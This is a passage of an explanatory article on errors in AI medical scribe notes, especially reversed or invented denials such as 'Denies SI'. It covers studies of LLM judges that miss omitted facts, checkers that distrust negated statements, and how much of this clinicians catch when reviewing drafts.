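One of the published examples reverses a statement about sleep. The original reads "sleeps [feels like it, doesn't look at the clock]", and the new version reads "She sleeps but feels like she doesn't". A patient who thought she was sleeping now appears to have a sleep problem. None of the published examples turns a denial of suicidality into a report of it, or the reverse.

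The counts are rough because agreement among the psychiatrists, corrected for chance, was 0.64, just below the usual minimum of 0.67. Ozkara Menekseoglu and colleagues expect newer models to make fewer errors of some kinds.

### Checking a note with a second model

Some developers have a second model, called an LLM judge, compare each note with its transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an August 2026 paper from the team behind the scribe audit, tested such judges on 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a correct version and one with a single planted error. The error was a missing fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202.

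The researchers first measured how often a judge rated the flawed note below the correct one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.50. Eight versions of the judge scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. A judge can check "Denies SI" against what the patient said, but when a denial is missing, the note has no statement to check.

In practice, a judge checks one note at a time, without a correct version to compare it with. The table shows how often four methods flagged notes with a missing fact and notes with no errors.

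| Method | Notes with a missing fact flagged (%) | Correct notes flagged (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes or no, one answer | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Score from 0 to 10, eight answers combined | 8.3 | 6.5 |
| List the facts in the transcript, then check each one | 24.6 | 2.7 |
| Both steps in a single prompt | 36.9 | 6.2 |

Changing the wording, the answer format or the number of answers mostly changed how many notes the judges flagged, whether or not anything was missing. Listing the facts first worked better because it turned one open question into many specific ones. Even so, the better of the two methods missed 63 percent of the notes with a missing fact. The comparison also somewhat favors the single prompt, because the researchers let that model, but not the ordinary judges, reason before answering.

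The list can be used to catch a missing denial only if it includes what the patient said she didn't have. Both methods also failed when a fact missing from one place appeared elsewhere in the note. Such repetition is common, and in the correct notes, 32 percent of the facts appeared in more than one place.

Listing facts first doesn't help with every task. When Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 extract facts from the transcript before writing the note, it made 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions, compared with 4 and 24 under one of their ordinary prompts. If the model no longer works from the transcript when it writes the note, it can't recover facts that were lost or garbled during extraction.

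An invented denial is probably harder to catch than a reversed one because the judge has to notice that something is missing from the transcript, such as a question about suicide. The scores above combine all 202 added or altered facts, so they don't show how well judges do on denials alone.

### Checkers that distrust "not"

A checker can also reject a denial that is correct. For *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) had GPT-4o insert one "not" into each of a set of statements used to test hallucination detection, which made true statements false and false ones true. After checks by GPT-4o and the researchers, 1,950 pairs remained. Four small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then judged both versions.

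On the largest group of statements, the models accepted 56 percent of the true ones without "not" but only 14 percent of the true ones with it. They caught 82 percent of the false statements with "not", compared with 68 percent of those without it, because they called most statements containing "not" hallucinations. These percentages combine the published counts for the four models. Giving the models worked examples or telling them to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

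In a clinic, where most denials are true, a checker with this bias would raise many false alarms.

The bias may be smaller in practice, because the statements were about general topics and the models were much weaker than the ones in the 2026 audit. Some of the labels are also debatable. If a text never mentions a claim, it doesn't support the claim's negation either, so there is some reason to label the negation unsupported. In a clinic, a checker should label a denial unsupported if nobody gave it.

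### From draft to signed record

Fox and colleagues and Asgari and colleagues audited drafts that no clinician had corrected. Such audits can show that a product makes a certain kind of error and which parts of a note deserve a second look, but not how many errors reach a signed record. Yet regulators rely on clinicians to correct the drafts. In Great Britain, a scribe that summarizes a consultation for a clinician to review doesn't count as a medical device.

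The closest evidence on how many errors reviewers catch comes from AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, physicians in an earlier experiment caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in such messages, whether something was wrong or missing. If clinicians caught the same share of the reversals that survived the strict audit, about 3 percent of signed notes would still contain one. This figure is only an illustration, because clinicians may catch more errors when they have just seen the patient, and the strict audit probably left out many real errors.

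Reversed denials should be easier for doctors to catch than invented ones, though nobody seems to have tested this. A doctor will probably remember a patient who reported wanting to die, and notice if the draft reads "Denies SI" (suicidal ideation). She is less likely to remember that she never asked about suicidal thoughts, particularly if "Denies SI" appears in a list that looks like her usual one.

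Fox and colleagues cite a pilot study of real visits in which physicians reviewed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and found accidental omissions in 18 percent. This shows that clinicians catch some errors, but the physicians could report only the ones they noticed.

It is also unclear whether AI scribes make the record worse. Fox and colleagues had no clinician-written notes for comparison, and clinicians themselves can enter a standard list of denials without asking every question. In one company's evaluation of its own product, reviewers found hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI-written notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes on the same visits.

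Once a clinician signs a note containing an invented denial, later notes may copy it, and any program that searches the chart will treat it as the patient's own answer. A hospital could measure the problem by keeping the recording, the draft and the signed note for a random sample of visits, with the patients' consent. The sample would have to be large, because even if reviewers found no false denials in 300 signed notes, the true rate could still be as high as 1 percent.
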